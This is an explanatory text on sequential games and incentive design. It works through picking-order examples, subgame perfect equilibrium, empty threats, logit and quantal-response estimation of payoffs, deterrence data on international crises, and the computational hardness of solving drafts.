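# Sequential games among selfish players and the design of incentives for them

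## What a sequential game is and what a designer can change

In a sequential game, several parties choose in turn from a limited set of options, and what each of them gets depends on the choices of all. Examples include chess, a market in which a newcomer decides whether to enter and the established firm then decides whether to start a price war, and the yearly draft in which the teams of an American sports league take turns choosing new athletes. Game theory, the study of such interactions, took shape as a discipline with *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Much of it concerns predicting what people will do under given rules. Someone designing a draft, an auction or a regulation has the reverse problem of finding rules that lead to an acceptable result when people follow their own preferences.

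### Players and what they want

A player is anyone who makes choices in the game according to their own preferences. Theorists describe those preferences with payoffs, which are numbers for how much a player values each outcome and need not be amounts of money. Players are selfish only in the sense that each acts on their own preferences, which may include concern for others.

Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*, uses the British television show *Golden Balls* to show that a player's best choice depends on her preferences as well as on the rules and the money. Two contestants each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" $100,000. If both split, each gets half. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. A contestant who cares only about her own winnings never does worse by stealing. But if she prefers an even split to taking the whole sum, and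 would rather the other contestant get the money than nobody when she gets nothing herself, then splitting is better for her whatever the other does. Bonanno says that even game theorists sometimes make the common mistake of assuming that players are "selfish and greedy" in the everyday sense.

A game is non-cooperative when the players cannot make binding agreements. They may be able to talk, promise and threaten, but nothing outside the game forces them to keep their word. Bonanno gives the example of an industry where antitrust law forbids the firms to agree on prices. Players can still help each other if doing so is in their own interest when they act.

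### Two players and three items

*Equilibria of Round-Robin* (Goldberg, Hollender and Tyrovolas, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by inspection. Players A and B divide three items, x, y and z, by picking in the order A, B, A. A values x at 3, y at 2 and z at 1. B values x at 1, y at 3 and z at 2. Each player's payoff is the total value they place on the items they get.

A game tree is a diagram of who moves when, what they can choose, and what each player gets at every possible end. Here the tree starts with three branches, one for each item A might take. Each branch leads to a point where B chooses between the two remaining items and A then has to accept the last one, so the tree has six ends.

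| A takes first | B takes | A takes last | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | y | z | 4 | 3 |
| x | z | y | 5 | 2 |
| y | x | z | 3 | 1 |
| y | z | x | 5 | 2 |
| z | x | y | 3 | 1 |
| z | y | x | 4 | 3 |

Suppose both players pick honestly, each taking their favourite of the remaining items. A takes x, B takes y, and A gets z, which gives A a payoff of 4. If A instead takes y first, B takes z over x, and A then gets x for a payoff of 5. A can safely leave x for later because B prefers z, so A can use the first turn to take y before B does.

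Sports teams do the same. Goldberg and colleagues describe teams that use early picks on popular athletes and later picks on better athletes whom fewer rivals want. The Seattle Seahawks got Russell Wilson, one of their most successful players, this way. By the researchers' very conservative estimate, the contracts that go with the National Basketball Association draft are worth 100 million dollars.

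A strategy is a full plan that covers every situation in which the player might have to move. B moves only once in the picking game, but B's strategy needs three entries: what to take if A has taken x, if A has taken y, and if A has taken z. With two options in each case, B has eight strategies. Osborne (2004), in *Extensive Games with Perfect Information*, explains that a player who tells an agent their strategy has told the agent enough to play on their behalf, whatever the others do. The plan must cover even situations that the player's own earlier moves rule out, and Osborne concedes that "strategy" is a poor word for such a plan.

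Before choosing, B sees what A has taken. When every player knows all earlier moves, the game has perfect information. Many games lack it, and MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) uses poker as the typical example, since no player knows the others' hands. An information set is a group of points in the tree that the player to move cannot tell apart. The player makes one choice for the whole group, so a strategy specifies one choice for each information set. Course notes from Stanford include the condition that the same options must be open at every point in the group, since otherwise the player could use the options to tell the points apart. This is why asking B to look away would not hide A's first pick, as B could work it out from the two items left on the table.

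### An empty threat

To predict play, theorists look for an equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single player gains by switching. In a rather silly Nash equilibrium of the picking game, both players always take the alphabetically first item on the table. A takes x, B takes y, A takes z, and the payoffs are 4 and 3, as under honest picking. If A opens with y or z instead, B takes x, and A ends with y and z, worth only 3. B cannot gain by switching either, because they already get their favourite item.

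B deters A from opening with y by planning to take x whenever A does not. But B values x at 1 and z at 2, so if A did open with y, B would have to give up a point to punish A. The threat is empty because there is no later round in which B could benefit from the punishment. It survives in a Nash equilibrium because A never opens with y, so B loses nothing by planning a reply it never has to make.

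If A believed the threat and opened with x, B would get 3 instead of 2. A binding contract to take x after y would make the threat credible, but non-cooperative play excludes such contracts. Sometimes a player can get the same effect by destroying an option. In one of Osborne's exercises, an army holds an island with a bridge to its own mainland, and a fight is the worst outcome for both sides. The army does better if it burns the bridge, because an enemy who knows that the army can no longer retreat will not attack.

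Reinhard Selten ruled out empty threats by strengthening the definition of equilibrium. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that forms a game of its own, including parts that are never reached. After A takes y, B chooses between x and z in the game that remains. Taking x is a mistake in that game, so the alphabetical plans are not subgame perfect. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, B takes y if it is still available and z if it is not, and A, who can foresee this, takes y first. The players pick y, z and x in that order, and the payoffs are 5 and 2. In the *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, which Nash and Selten shared with John Harsanyi, Mäler said that excluding empty threats and promises let Selten make stronger predictions. Selten first called the concept "perfect", but renamed it "subgame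 perfect" in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, judging the original name premature because some difficulties with unreached parts of a game remained.

Every finite game with perfect information has a subgame perfect equilibrium. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, credit this result to Harold Kuhn in 1950 and the concept, which came later, to Selten. At each of the last decisions in the tree, the player has finitely many options, so at least one is best. Replacing each of these decisions with the payoffs from its best option makes the decisions just before them the last ones. Repeating this step back to the start of the game gives a best choice at every decision. This procedure, called backward induction, also works for larger trees. The result can fail if a player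 has infinitely many options. In Osborne's counterexample, a single player names any number below 1 and receives that number as a payoff. A higher number is always available, so no choice is best and no equilibrium exists.

A game may have more than one equilibrium, though. Apt and Simon show that a game has only one if no player, at any point where they move, would get the same payoff at two of the ends that can still be reached. This condition is stricter than necessary, since the picking game violates it (A gets 5 at two different ends) but still has only one subgame perfect equilibrium. Goldberg and colleagues found a picking game with three players and six items that has two equilibrium outcomes, although no player is indifferent between any two sets of items. The first player has two equally good opening moves and gets 40 either way. The second and third players get 34 and 33 after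 one of those moves, and 40 and 17 after the other, so the payoffs alone don't determine what the third player will get.

### The designer

The designer is the person or body that sets rules or payments to reach their own aim. The rules (who may do what, when, and with what result) make up a mechanism. Tamer Başar notes in *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control* that Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson received the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for laying the foundations of mechanism design theory.

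A common aim is to maximize welfare, the sum of all players' payoffs. A's trick in the picking game doesn't change welfare, since honest picking gives A 4 and B 3, strategic picking gives A 5 and B 2, and both sum to 7. A designer who cares about an even division has reason to object to the trick. A designer who wants the largest sum has reason to object to the picking order. Giving x to A and the other two items to B would bring the sum to 8, but the order A, B, A always gives A two items.

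The designer usually cannot see the payoffs. Someone who watched A take y first and x last would naturally but wrongly conclude that A likes y best. Mäler's example is a government that wants to deregulate a firm but does not know the firm's costs, while the firm's managers do. The designer also cannot force the players' choices, and telling them to pick honestly is useless when nobody can check whether they did. Gul (1997), in *A Nobel Prize for Game Theorists*, credits the economist William Vickrey with an early and striking grasp of how much these limits matter. In 1961 Vickrey examined a claim that a socialist government with a powerful enough computer could reproduce the results of markets. Earlier discussion had focused on the difficulty of computing the right prices, but Vickrey looked at incentives. On this view, a government can achieve only the outcomes that people will bring about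 when each of them acts on their own preferences.

Within these limits, a designer can change the order of moves, what players know when they move, the payments, the rules for reporting private facts, and the amount of competition.

Changing the order of turns can be enough by itself to raise the sum. With the order A, B, B, A, A takes x, B takes y and z, and the sum rises to 8. What players know when they choose can matter as much. Suppose that A and B each submit a ranking of the items without seeing the other's, and a clerk then picks for them in the order A, B, A. If both write x, y, z, neither gains by writing anything else, by the same arithmetic as before. But B's threat is now credible, because the clerk will carry it out. Switching from turn-by-turn picking to rankings submitted in advance can also affect fairness. Goldberg and colleagues constructed a case with three players in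 which turn-by-turn picking always ends with one player envying another's items, even after any single item is removed from the envied set. Earlier work had shown that no Nash equilibrium has this defect when players submit rankings in advance and each values a set of items at the sum of its items' values.

Payments change the values at the ends of the tree. Opening with y gains A one point, so if the values are sums of money, a fee of more than 1 on that opening makes A settle for x and z. Punishment works the same way. In Thomas Hobbes's case for government, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents it, people hire a ruler to punish anyone who breaks a promise, and keeping promises is in everyone's interest once the punishment outweighs the gain from breaking one. To set the fee or the punishment, the designer needs some idea of what the players stand to gain.

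A designer can ask players what they want and set rules for what follows from each answer. Those rules have to give players a reason to answer honestly, because otherwise they may gain by lying. If B gives the clerk an honest ranking, A gets 4 by also being honest but 5 by putting y on top. Gul notes that Vickrey raised the same worry in 1960 about ways of combining individual preferences into a social ranking, some of which give people a reason to misstate what they want.

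Competition can reveal what players would otherwise keep private. Suppose again that the values are in money, and that the designer auctions the right to pick first and last. This position is worth 5 to A, and the single pick in the middle is worth 3, so A will bid up to 2. For B, the two positions are worth 5 and 2, so B will bid up to 3. B wins, gets y and z, and leaves x to A. Together, the items are then worth 8 to their owners, and the designer did not need to know anyone's values beforehand. The United States Federal Communications Commission used game theory in the 1990s to help design a $7 billion auction of radio spectrum, and Bonanno notes that the bidders used it too.

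A designer needs to know what game people are already playing to choose sensibly among these changes, so the first step is to write down the tree and estimate what the players want. Solving the game from the last move backwards predicts how they will play, and comparing that prediction with the best possible outcome shows how much is lost through selfish play. The loss may be too small to justify interfering. The designer can then consider a new order of moves, payments, rules that bring out private facts, a form of those rules in which players can recognise that honesty is in their interest, and competition. The designer then has to test with real players, because the predictions can fail even in very simple games. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to share a good and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. Apt and Simon report that people do not often play an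 equilibrium of this game.

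## Writing down the game and estimating what players want

Suppose a supermarket chain, the entrant, is deciding whether to open in a town where another chain, the incumbent, has the only store. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0. If it enters, the incumbent can fight with a price war, which gives the entrant −1 and the incumbent 0, or accommodate by sharing the market, which gives each of them 2. We can solve this entry game by working backwards from the last move. The incumbent would accommodate, since 2 is more than 0, so the entrant enters.

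To write down even this small tree, an analyst has to decide who the players are, what they can do, who moves when, what each mover has seen and what each outcome is worth. A mistake about any of these can change the prediction.

### Drawing the tree

The player at each decision in the tree should be whoever actually makes that decision. If the incumbent's owner rewards a manager for market share, the manager may start a price war that the owner would rather avoid, and a tree with the owner as the player would wrongly predict no price war. Merging several players into one is also a problem, because it leaves out what each expects the others to do. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003), in *Strategic Misspecification in Regression Models*, criticise studies of international crises that treat two hostile states as one decision-maker choosing among options such as war.

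The game should include every option a player would seriously consider. Suppose the incumbent can also buy the entrant out, which would give the incumbent 3 and the entrant 1. The entrant still enters, but now it does so to sell. A regulator who left out the buyout would predict two competing stores, when the actual result would be a monopoly.

The original tree doesn't need a payoff for the incumbent when the entrant stays out, because the incumbent then has nothing to decide. The payoff is needed if the incumbent moves first. Suppose the incumbent earns 5 when it is alone and can start by signing a contract that forces it to fight any entrant. It signs, and the entrant stays out.

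The equilibria also depend on what the incumbent knows when it chooses. Suppose it must decide whether to budget for a price war before it learns whether anyone has entered, and an unused budget costs it nothing. The two firms then in effect choose at the same time. There is still an equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates, but there is also one in which the entrant stays out because the incumbent budgets for war. Subgame perfection does not rule out this threat of war, because the incumbent can't change its decision after the entrant arrives.

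Payoffs are easy to get wrong because nobody can see them. If a price war in this town would scare newcomers away from the incumbent's other stores, fighting may be worth 3 to the incumbent rather than 0, in which case it fights and the entrant stays out. Predicting what an incumbent that never errs will do requires knowing only that it prefers accommodating to fighting. But an entrant that is unsure how the incumbent will respond also needs to know the size of its own payoffs. If it gains 2 when the incumbent accommodates and loses 1 when the incumbent fights, it should enter only if the chance of a fight is below two thirds.

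### From choices to payoffs

Analysts usually infer payoffs from what players have chosen in the past. This works badly if the model assumes that players always choose their best option. A single price war would refute the model, and a hundred accommodations would show only that accommodating is better, not by how much. Logit choice assumes instead that players choose better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing option i, with payoff uᵢ, is

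P(i) = exp(λuᵢ) / [exp(λu₁) + exp(λu₂) + …]

where the sum runs over all the options. The number λ is the player's precision. At λ = 0 the player picks at random, and as λ grows the probability of the best option approaches 1. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, trace the idea to psychologists who asked people which of two lights or sounds was more intense, and found some randomness in the answers when the two were close.

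With λ = 1, the incumbent accommodates with probability e²/(e² + e⁰), or about 0.88. If fighting were worth 1.9 instead of 0, the probability would be only 0.52, although accommodating would still be the better option. Analysts can therefore use the frequency of accommodation to estimate the size of the payoff difference. The natural logarithm of the probability of accommodating divided by the probability of fighting, known as the log-odds, equals λ times the payoff difference, which is 2 when fighting is worth 0. Analysts cannot separate λ from the payoffs using choices alone, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. They therefore fix the scale by convention, for example by setting λ to 1.

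The entrant's choice is harder to interpret because it depends on what the entrant expects the incumbent to do. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extends logit choice to game trees. In a quantal response equilibrium, players choose with error and allow for the errors of others. Where players can see all earlier moves, the analyst solves the game backwards as usual, but uses choice probabilities at each move instead of best choices. If the incumbent accommodates with probability 0.88, entering is worth 0.88 × 2 + 0.12 × (−1) = 1.64 to the entrant. Staying out is worth 0, so the entrant enters with probability e^1.64/(e^1.64 + 1), or about 0.84. The model treats a player who moves several times as a separate agent at each move, with new errors each time. As λ grows, the probabilities in the entry game approach the subgame perfect equilibrium.

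Signorino (1999), in *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, showed how to turn such trees into statistical models for data from outside the laboratory. The entry game shows what the data must contain. Log-odds of 1.64 in favour of entry reveal only a mixture of the entrant's two payoffs, call them A if the incumbent accommodates and F if it fights. Suppose there is a second group of towns where price wars cost the incumbent less. There it accommodates half the time, and entrants come in with probability 0.62, which means log-odds of about 0.5. The two groups give two equations:

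0.88A + 0.12F = 1.64

0.5A + 0.5F = 0.5

The solution is A = 2 and F = −1. The method works only because the incumbent's cost of a price war affects the entrant solely through the incumbent's behaviour. If it also changed the entrant's own payoffs, the second group would add two unknowns but only one equation. *Estimating Static Models of Strategic Interactions* (Bajari, Hong and colleagues, 2005) requires the same kind of factor for games in which players choose simultaneously. One example is a firm's productivity, which affects its rivals' profits only through what the firm does. The paper also has to assume the distribution of the errors, because even with a single decision-maker, the errors and the payoffs cannot both be recovered from the data.

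Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok argued in 2008 that quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make errors, can fit any behaviour in its most general form. Goeree and colleagues reply that this is true only if the errors may systematically favour some options over others. If the errors for all options are drawn independently from the same distribution, the model predicts that a player with two options will choose the better one at least half the time, which data can contradict.

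Logit predictions depend on details of the tree that would not matter to a perfect reasoner. If an analyst lists "price war" and "advertising war" as separate options with the same payoffs, the incumbent has two ways of fighting by mistake, so the probability of accommodation falls from 0.88 to 0.79 and the probability of entry from 0.84 to 0.80. McKelvey and Palfrey count some sensitivity to such details in the model's favour because it matches certain experimental results. Analysts should therefore not split or merge options carelessly.

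### What an ordinary logit misses

An ordinary logit regression predicts entry from a weighted sum of measured factors, without modeling the incumbent's reply. Fitted to the first group of towns, it would estimate the value of entering at 1.64. That estimate is correct as long as incumbents keep behaving the same way, but a designer often wants to know what happens when their behavior changes. If a new rule raised the incumbent's payoff from fighting from 0 to 4, the incumbent would accommodate with probability 0.12 and the probability of entry would fall to 0.34, but the regression would still predict 0.84.

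Adding the incumbent's payoff as another factor does not fix the problem, because its effect depends on the entrant's own payoffs. Signorino and Yilmaz showed this with simulated data from a game tree of the same shape. An attacker either leaves a defender alone or attacks, and the defender then either resists, which means war, or capitulates. The attacker's payoffs from capitulation and war, and the defender's payoff from war, varied at random around zero, each with a true weight of 1. Over 2,000 simulated data sets of 2,000 observations each, ordinary logit gave average weights of 0.49 for the attacker's payoffs and 0.000 for the defender's. The attacker's weights were roughly half their true value because capitulation and war each follow only about half of attacks.

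Attackers who preferred capitulation to war attacked less often when the defender was keener to fight, and attackers who preferred war attacked more often. These effects cancelled out, so a researcher would have wrongly concluded that attackers don't care how willing the defender is to fight. With other average payoffs, ordinary logit can even get the direction of the effect wrong. More data do not help, because the model has the wrong form. When Signorino and Yilmaz spread the payoffs more widely, the estimated probability of attack was sometimes off by more than 0.4.

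### Where the randomness comes from

So far the randomness has come from players' mistakes. Signorino (2003), in *Structure and Uncertainty in Discrete Choice Models*, calls this agent error and considers two other sources of randomness. With private information, players make no mistakes, but each knows something about their own payoffs that the others and the analyst do not. With regressor error, the players know each other's payoffs and only the analyst's data are incomplete.

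These assumptions lead to different formulas, which the table shows for the entry game. In the table, p is the probability that the incumbent accommodates. The errors are independent and normally distributed with variance σ², and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a payoff advantage into a probability.

| Source of randomness | Who is unsure of the incumbent's reply | Probability of entry |
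|---|---|---|
| Agent error | Entrant and analyst | Φ[(2p − (1 − p)) / √(2σ²)] |
| Private information | Entrant and analyst | Φ[(2p − (1 − p)) / √(σ²(p² + (1 − p)² + 1))] |
| Regressor error | Analyst only | pΦ[2 / √(2σ²)] + (1 − p)Φ[−1 / √(2σ²)] |

In the first two rows, the entrant weighs the two possible replies before choosing. In the last row, the entrant knows which reply is coming, and the analyst averages over the two cases.

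The difference can be large. One of Signorino's examples amounts to an entry game in which the entrant gets 1 if the incumbent accommodates and −10 if the incumbent fights, while the incumbent gets only 0.5 more by accommodating than by fighting. With σ² = 1 and private information, the firms almost never share the market, because the entrant won't risk a loss of 10. With regressor error they share it about half the time, because the entrant can tell when the incumbent will accommodate.

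Signorino also simulated data from players with private information and fitted all three models. The agent-error model did almost as well as the correct one. The regressor-error model gave biased estimates, and in the worst cases its predicted probabilities were far off. So in a tree this small, it matters little whether the analyst assumes that players make mistakes or that they have private information, though Signorino expects the distinction to matter more in larger trees. But the analyst does need to know whether the players can observe each other's payoffs.

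### An application to 58 crises

*A Unified Theory and Test of Extended Immediate Deterrence* (Signorino and Tarar, 2006) applies the private-information model to 58 crises between 1885 and 1983 in which one state threatened the protégé of another, the defender. The game tree has the same shape as the entry game's. The attacker either holds back or attacks the protégé, and if it attacks, the defender either goes to war or gives in. The attacker went ahead in 24 of the crises. Signorino and Tarar set the defender's payoff from giving in to 0 and estimated the payoffs from war as weighted sums of measured factors. One unit of payoff equals one standard deviation of the private part of a payoff.

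| Factor | Effect on defender's payoff from war | Effect on attacker's payoff from war |
|---|---|---|
| Defender has nuclear weapons | +6.65 | −9.18 |
| Troops at the scene (ratio of defender's side to attacker's) | +5.49 | −12.57 |
| Defender and protégé have a military alliance | +13.46 | +12.68 |
| Protégé's reliance on defender for arms (scale of 1 to 10) | −1.76 | −0.86 |

Nuclear weapons and troops have the expected effects, but the estimated effect of arms supplies on the defender's willingness to fight is surprisingly negative. Signorino and Tarar suggest that states send arms to a protégé when they do not plan to defend it themselves. They warn against reading the estimates as causes, and a designer should heed the warning, because cutting off arms supplies would probably not make a defender more willing to fight.

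Oddly, an alliance seems to make war more attractive to the attacker. This is probably because the game tree leaves out the attacker's earlier decision to make a threat, and a state that threatens a protégé with a formal ally is likely to be ready for war. Signorino and Tarar lacked the data to include that decision.

The model reproduces the outcome of 93.1% of the crises and the attacker's choice in 96.5%. Always predicting "no attack" would have been right in 59%. But the final model has 21 coefficients for 58 crises, and Signorino and Tarar had already dropped the statistically insignificant factors. The fit is therefore weak evidence of how well the model would predict crises outside the data.

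### Games without a last move

Firms enter and leave markets over many years, and each has to consider how its choice today will affect its rivals later. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (Aguirregabiria and Mira, 2007) gives the example of supermarkets that decide each period whether to operate in a small city. A store's profit depends on the size of the market, the number of rivals, its fixed costs, a one-off cost if it is new, and a random shock that only the store observes. The direct way to estimate these costs is to try many values, solve the game for each, and keep the values that make the observed choices most likely. The computation grows exponentially with the number of firms, and if a trial value allows several equilibria, the analyst also has to find them all.

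Two-step estimators avoid solving the game. The analyst first measures how often firms operate in each situation, for example in a large market where one rival is already present. These frequencies stand in for what the firms expect of each other. Given those expectations, each firm faces an ordinary decision problem with one best answer, and the analyst looks for the payoffs that make the observed choices most likely. The example of the two groups of towns above followed the same steps, first measuring the frequency of accommodation and then using it to infer the entrant's payoffs. Bajari and colleagues used a two-step estimator to study stock analysts' recommendations on technology companies between 1998 and 2003, and found that strategic motives appeared to matter in addition to the companies' prospects.

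But errors in the first step carry over into the second. With few observations of each situation, the frequencies are imprecise and the estimated payoffs can be badly biased. Sometimes the first step is impossible because markets differ in lasting ways that the analyst cannot observe. Aguirregabiria and Mira propose repeating the procedure. The analyst uses the estimated payoffs to compute new choice probabilities, replaces the frequencies with them, and estimates the payoffs again. Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, objected that this repetition has trouble converging to some equilibria, so the estimates may stay wrong no matter how much data there is. Dearing and Blevins, in *Efficient and Convergent Sequential Pseudo-Likelihood Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games*, offer a more stable version that considers all players' behaviour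 jointly.

The entry game has only one quantal response equilibrium for a given λ, because solving it backwards yields one probability for each option. Games without a last move can have several equilibria, even if the players never move at the same time. Blevins and Jeong (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Equilibria in Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Games*, studied two firms that get chances to enter or leave a market at random moments. They searched more than 100 million combinations of payoffs and other parameters and usually found a single equilibrium. But up to 16% of cases had several when the market could not profitably support both firms, the firms discounted the future at standard rates, and moves were not too rare. These cases typically had two stable equilibria, identical except that the firms' roles were swapped, and an unstable one in which both firms behaved alike.

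Payoffs are hard to recover because the same payoffs can produce different behaviour. If one firm dominates a market, it may have lower costs, or both firms may simply expect it to stay. In simulations by Blevins and Jeong, an estimator that solved the game and assumed a single equilibrium could settle on the unstable equilibrium, even though the data came from a stable one. A two-step estimator found the right equilibrium because the frequencies in its first step reflect how the firms actually behave. *Identification and Estimation of Continuous-Time Dynamic Discrete Choice Games* (2025) also recommends two-step methods for such games, but notes that existing ones require the analyst to know how often firms get a chance to move.

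Two-step methods also require that all the data come from one equilibrium, or that the analyst know which markets share one. If one chain dominates in half the towns and its rival in the other half, frequencies pooled over all the towns describe neither half. Even correct payoffs may not be enough to predict the effect of a new rule. When Blevins and Jeong simulated a subsidy for entry, which firm they predicted would end up in the market depended heavily on the equilibrium they assumed the firms would play afterwards.

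## Solving the game from the last move backwards

An analyst can predict play from a game tree and its payoffs by backward induction. Where players see all earlier moves, the analyst marks the best option for the player moving at each of the last decisions, replaces that decision with the payoffs the option leads to, and works back to the start in the same way. If several options tie, the analyst marks one and returns to the others later.

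### How fast the work grows

The procedure looks at each branch once, so the work is proportional to the size of the tree, but trees grow very quickly. When players take turns picking from n items, there are n options for the first pick, n − 1 for the next and so on, which makes n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible sequences. Levine and Stange (2011) point out in *How to Make the Most of a Shared Meal* that searching them all is typically infeasible even for games of moderate size.

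Much of that search is repetition. Suppose the players' values are additive, meaning that each player values a set of items at the sum of the items' values. The best way to continue then depends only on which items remain, not on who took the others. An analyst can therefore solve the game once for each set of remaining items and reuse the answer.

| Items | Sequences of picks | Sets of remaining items |
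|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 1,024 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | about 1 million |
| 60 | 8.3 × 10⁸¹ | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ |

A laptop can handle a million sets, but 60 items are still too many.

### A shortcut for two players

Kohler and Chandrasekaran (1971), in *A Class of Sequential Games*, showed how to solve the game without building the game tree when two players with additive values take turns picking items, as in a draft of football players. Their method goes through the picking order in reverse and gives each picker the remaining item that the other player values least.

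In the A, B, A example, A values x, y and z at 3, 2 and 1, and B values them at 1, 3 and 2. A has the last turn, and B values x least, so A gets x on that turn. B has the turn before that, and A values z less than y, so B gets z. A's first pick is then y. The players therefore pick y, then z, then x, the same order found by solving the full tree.

The method works because neither player takes their own least favourite item while any other remains. The player with the last turn can therefore safely leave the other player's least favourite item until that turn. Since both players know this, they can treat that item as settled and apply the same reasoning to the game with the remaining items.

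This only makes the method plausible. To prove that no other plan would do better, Levine and Stange count what each player loses. In the reverse pass, A loses an item on each of B's turns, always the one A values least among those left. A's payoff is what all the items are worth to A minus these losses. If A opens with a different item, B still has the same number of turns, so A loses the same number of items, but from a smaller selection. Levine and Stange show that each loss is then at least as big as the corresponding loss before, so A cannot gain. In the example, the three items are worth 6 to A in total, and A loses only z, worth 1. If A opened with x, A would lose y, worth 2.

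The method takes about as long as sorting two lists, so it can handle thousands of items. It uses only the players' rankings, so a designer doesn't need to know how strongly a player prefers one item to another. If one player follows the method, the other can do no better than to follow it too, even with much more computing power.

Kalinowski, Narodytska and colleagues (2013), in *Strategic Behavior when Allocating Indivisible Goods Sequentially*, proved that the shortcut works for two players with any picking order, and that every subgame perfect equilibrium gives the same final division if neither player values two items equally. In one of their examples, A picks strategically only to protect the items A would get if both players picked honestly. The order is A, B, A, B. A ranks four items p, q, r, s from best to worst, and B ranks them s, q, r, p. If both pick honestly, A gets p and q.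 But if A opens with p, a strategic B will take q and leave s for later, since A prefers r to s. A then ends up with p and r. To get both p and q, A must open with q instead of its favorite, p. This works because B ranks p last and will leave it for A's next pick.

The players in these examples care only about their own items, but rival sports teams may also want each other to do badly. Kohler and Chandrasekaran solved the case in which each player maximizes their own total minus the other's. The best move is then always to take the item with the highest combined value to the two players. In the A, B, A example, the combined values of x, y and z are 4, 5 and 3, so A takes y, B takes x, and A gets z. Taking x instead of z leaves B one point worse off and A two points worse off, so B now carries out the threat to take x, which was empty when B cared only about B's own items.

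### Where the shortcuts end

With three players, rankings are no longer enough. In another example from Kalinowski and colleagues, the players pick in the order A, B, C, A. A and C both rank four items p, q, r, s, while B ranks them r, s, p, q. If A opens with p, B takes r, C takes q, and A also gets s. If A opens with r, B takes s, C takes p, and A also gets q. A is therefore choosing between the best and worst items and the middle two. If A values the four items at 9, 4, 1 and 0, opening with p is better, by 9 to 5. If the values are 3, 2, 1 and 0, the two openings are equally good. If they are 1.7, 1.4, 1 and 0, opening with r is better, by 2.4 to 1.7. The analyst needs to know the sizes of the payoffs, which are harder to estimate than rankings.

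No fast method is known when the players have additive values and their number is fixed at three or more, and Goldberg and colleagues list the question as open. Kalinowski and colleagues proved that finding a subgame perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-hard when the number of players can grow without limit. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with no limit on time, using memory that is at most some fixed power of the problem's size. A fast method for any PSPACE-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PSPACE, which computer scientists widely believe is impossible.

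Goldberg and colleagues showed that two players are enough to make the problem PSPACE-hard if one of them has diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds less the more the player already has. Sports teams have preferences like this, since a second athlete for the same position is worth less than the first. In the draft used for the proof, A and B take turns choosing between pairs of items, and each choice sets one variable of a logical formula to true or false. A wants the formula to be true, and B wants it to be false. When only two items are left, A slightly prefers one if the formula is true and the other if it is false. Predicting which one A will take therefore requires working out whether A can force the formula to be true, which is a standard PSPACE-hard problem.

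In a simpler kind of diminishing returns, a team's value is the highest total it can reach by assigning its athletes to positions. With 11 teams, the problem is still NP-hard. NP-hard problems may be easier than PSPACE-hard ones, but no one knows a fast method for them either.

This means designers have no known software that can predict the result of every draft in a reasonable time. Faster computers help little, because adding a few more items cancels out the gain. These results are about the worst cases, though, and a particular draft may be easy to solve.

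Hardness also casts doubt on the prediction, since players who cannot compute an equilibrium may not play it. Levine and Stange quote a slogan from this line of research: "if your laptop can't find it, then, probably, neither can the market". Routing games have this problem too. *The Complexity of Sequential Routing Games* (Ismaili, 2018) studies travellers who choose their next road at each junction and queue behind one another. Finding a subgame perfect equilibrium is PSPACE-hard even if they choose one at a time. If several choose at once, there may be no equilibrium unless travellers can choose at random.

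### When there is more than one equilibrium

Even a game small enough to solve may have more than one solution. Goldberg and colleagues give a three-player game with two equilibrium outcomes. A, B and C pick in that order, twice each, and value the six items as follows.

| | u | v | w | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 16 | 32 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 4 | 2 | 32 | 16 | 1 |

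Suppose A opens with u. A would take v next, so B has to take it immediately. C then takes x because B would otherwise take it next. In the last round, A takes w, B takes y and C takes z. The payoffs are 40, 34 and 33.

Now suppose A opens with w and leaves u for later. Everyone can see that A will take u next, so v is safe for the moment. B uses the turn to take x, C's favourite, and C has to settle for y. Then A takes u, B takes v and C takes z. The payoffs are 40, 40 and 17.

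A gets u and w with either opening, so it has no reason to prefer one. Opening with u gives C 16 more points and B 6 fewer than the other opening does, so welfare is 107 in that equilibrium and 97 in the other. If the values are in money, C has reason to pay A to open with u, and could afford to outbid B.

An analyst whose software marks only one of several tied options will see one of these equilibria and may not realise that there is another, so it is worth solving the game again with the other option at every tie. Larger games may have too many equilibria to list. Goldberg and colleagues combined copies of this game, with suitably scaled values, to construct games in which the number of equilibrium outcomes doubles with every six items, giving at least 1,024 with 60 items.

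Ties can also produce predictions that make no sense. *The Curse of Ties in Congestion Games with Limited Lookahead* (Groenland and Schäfer, 2018) gives the example of two travellers who are going to the same place and choose their routes in turn. The metro takes 6 minutes. There is also one bike, which takes 3 minutes with one rider and 5 with two, followed by a walk of 1 minute by the short route or 2 by the long one. If the first traveller takes the bike, the second needs 6 minutes either by metro or by sharing the bike and walking the short route. Because these times are equal, the second traveller can plan to share the bike if the first chooses the short walk and to take the metro if the first chooses the long one. Given this plan, the first traveller needs 6 minutes with the short walk and 5 with the long one. So in one subgame perfect equilibrium, a traveller who wants to arrive as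 soon as possible takes the longer walk.

If the metro took a few seconds more or less, the second traveller would no longer be indifferent, and the first would take the short route. An analyst can test a prediction by changing the payoffs slightly in both directions. If the prediction disappears, it depended on the tie and on the first traveller somehow knowing how the second would break it.

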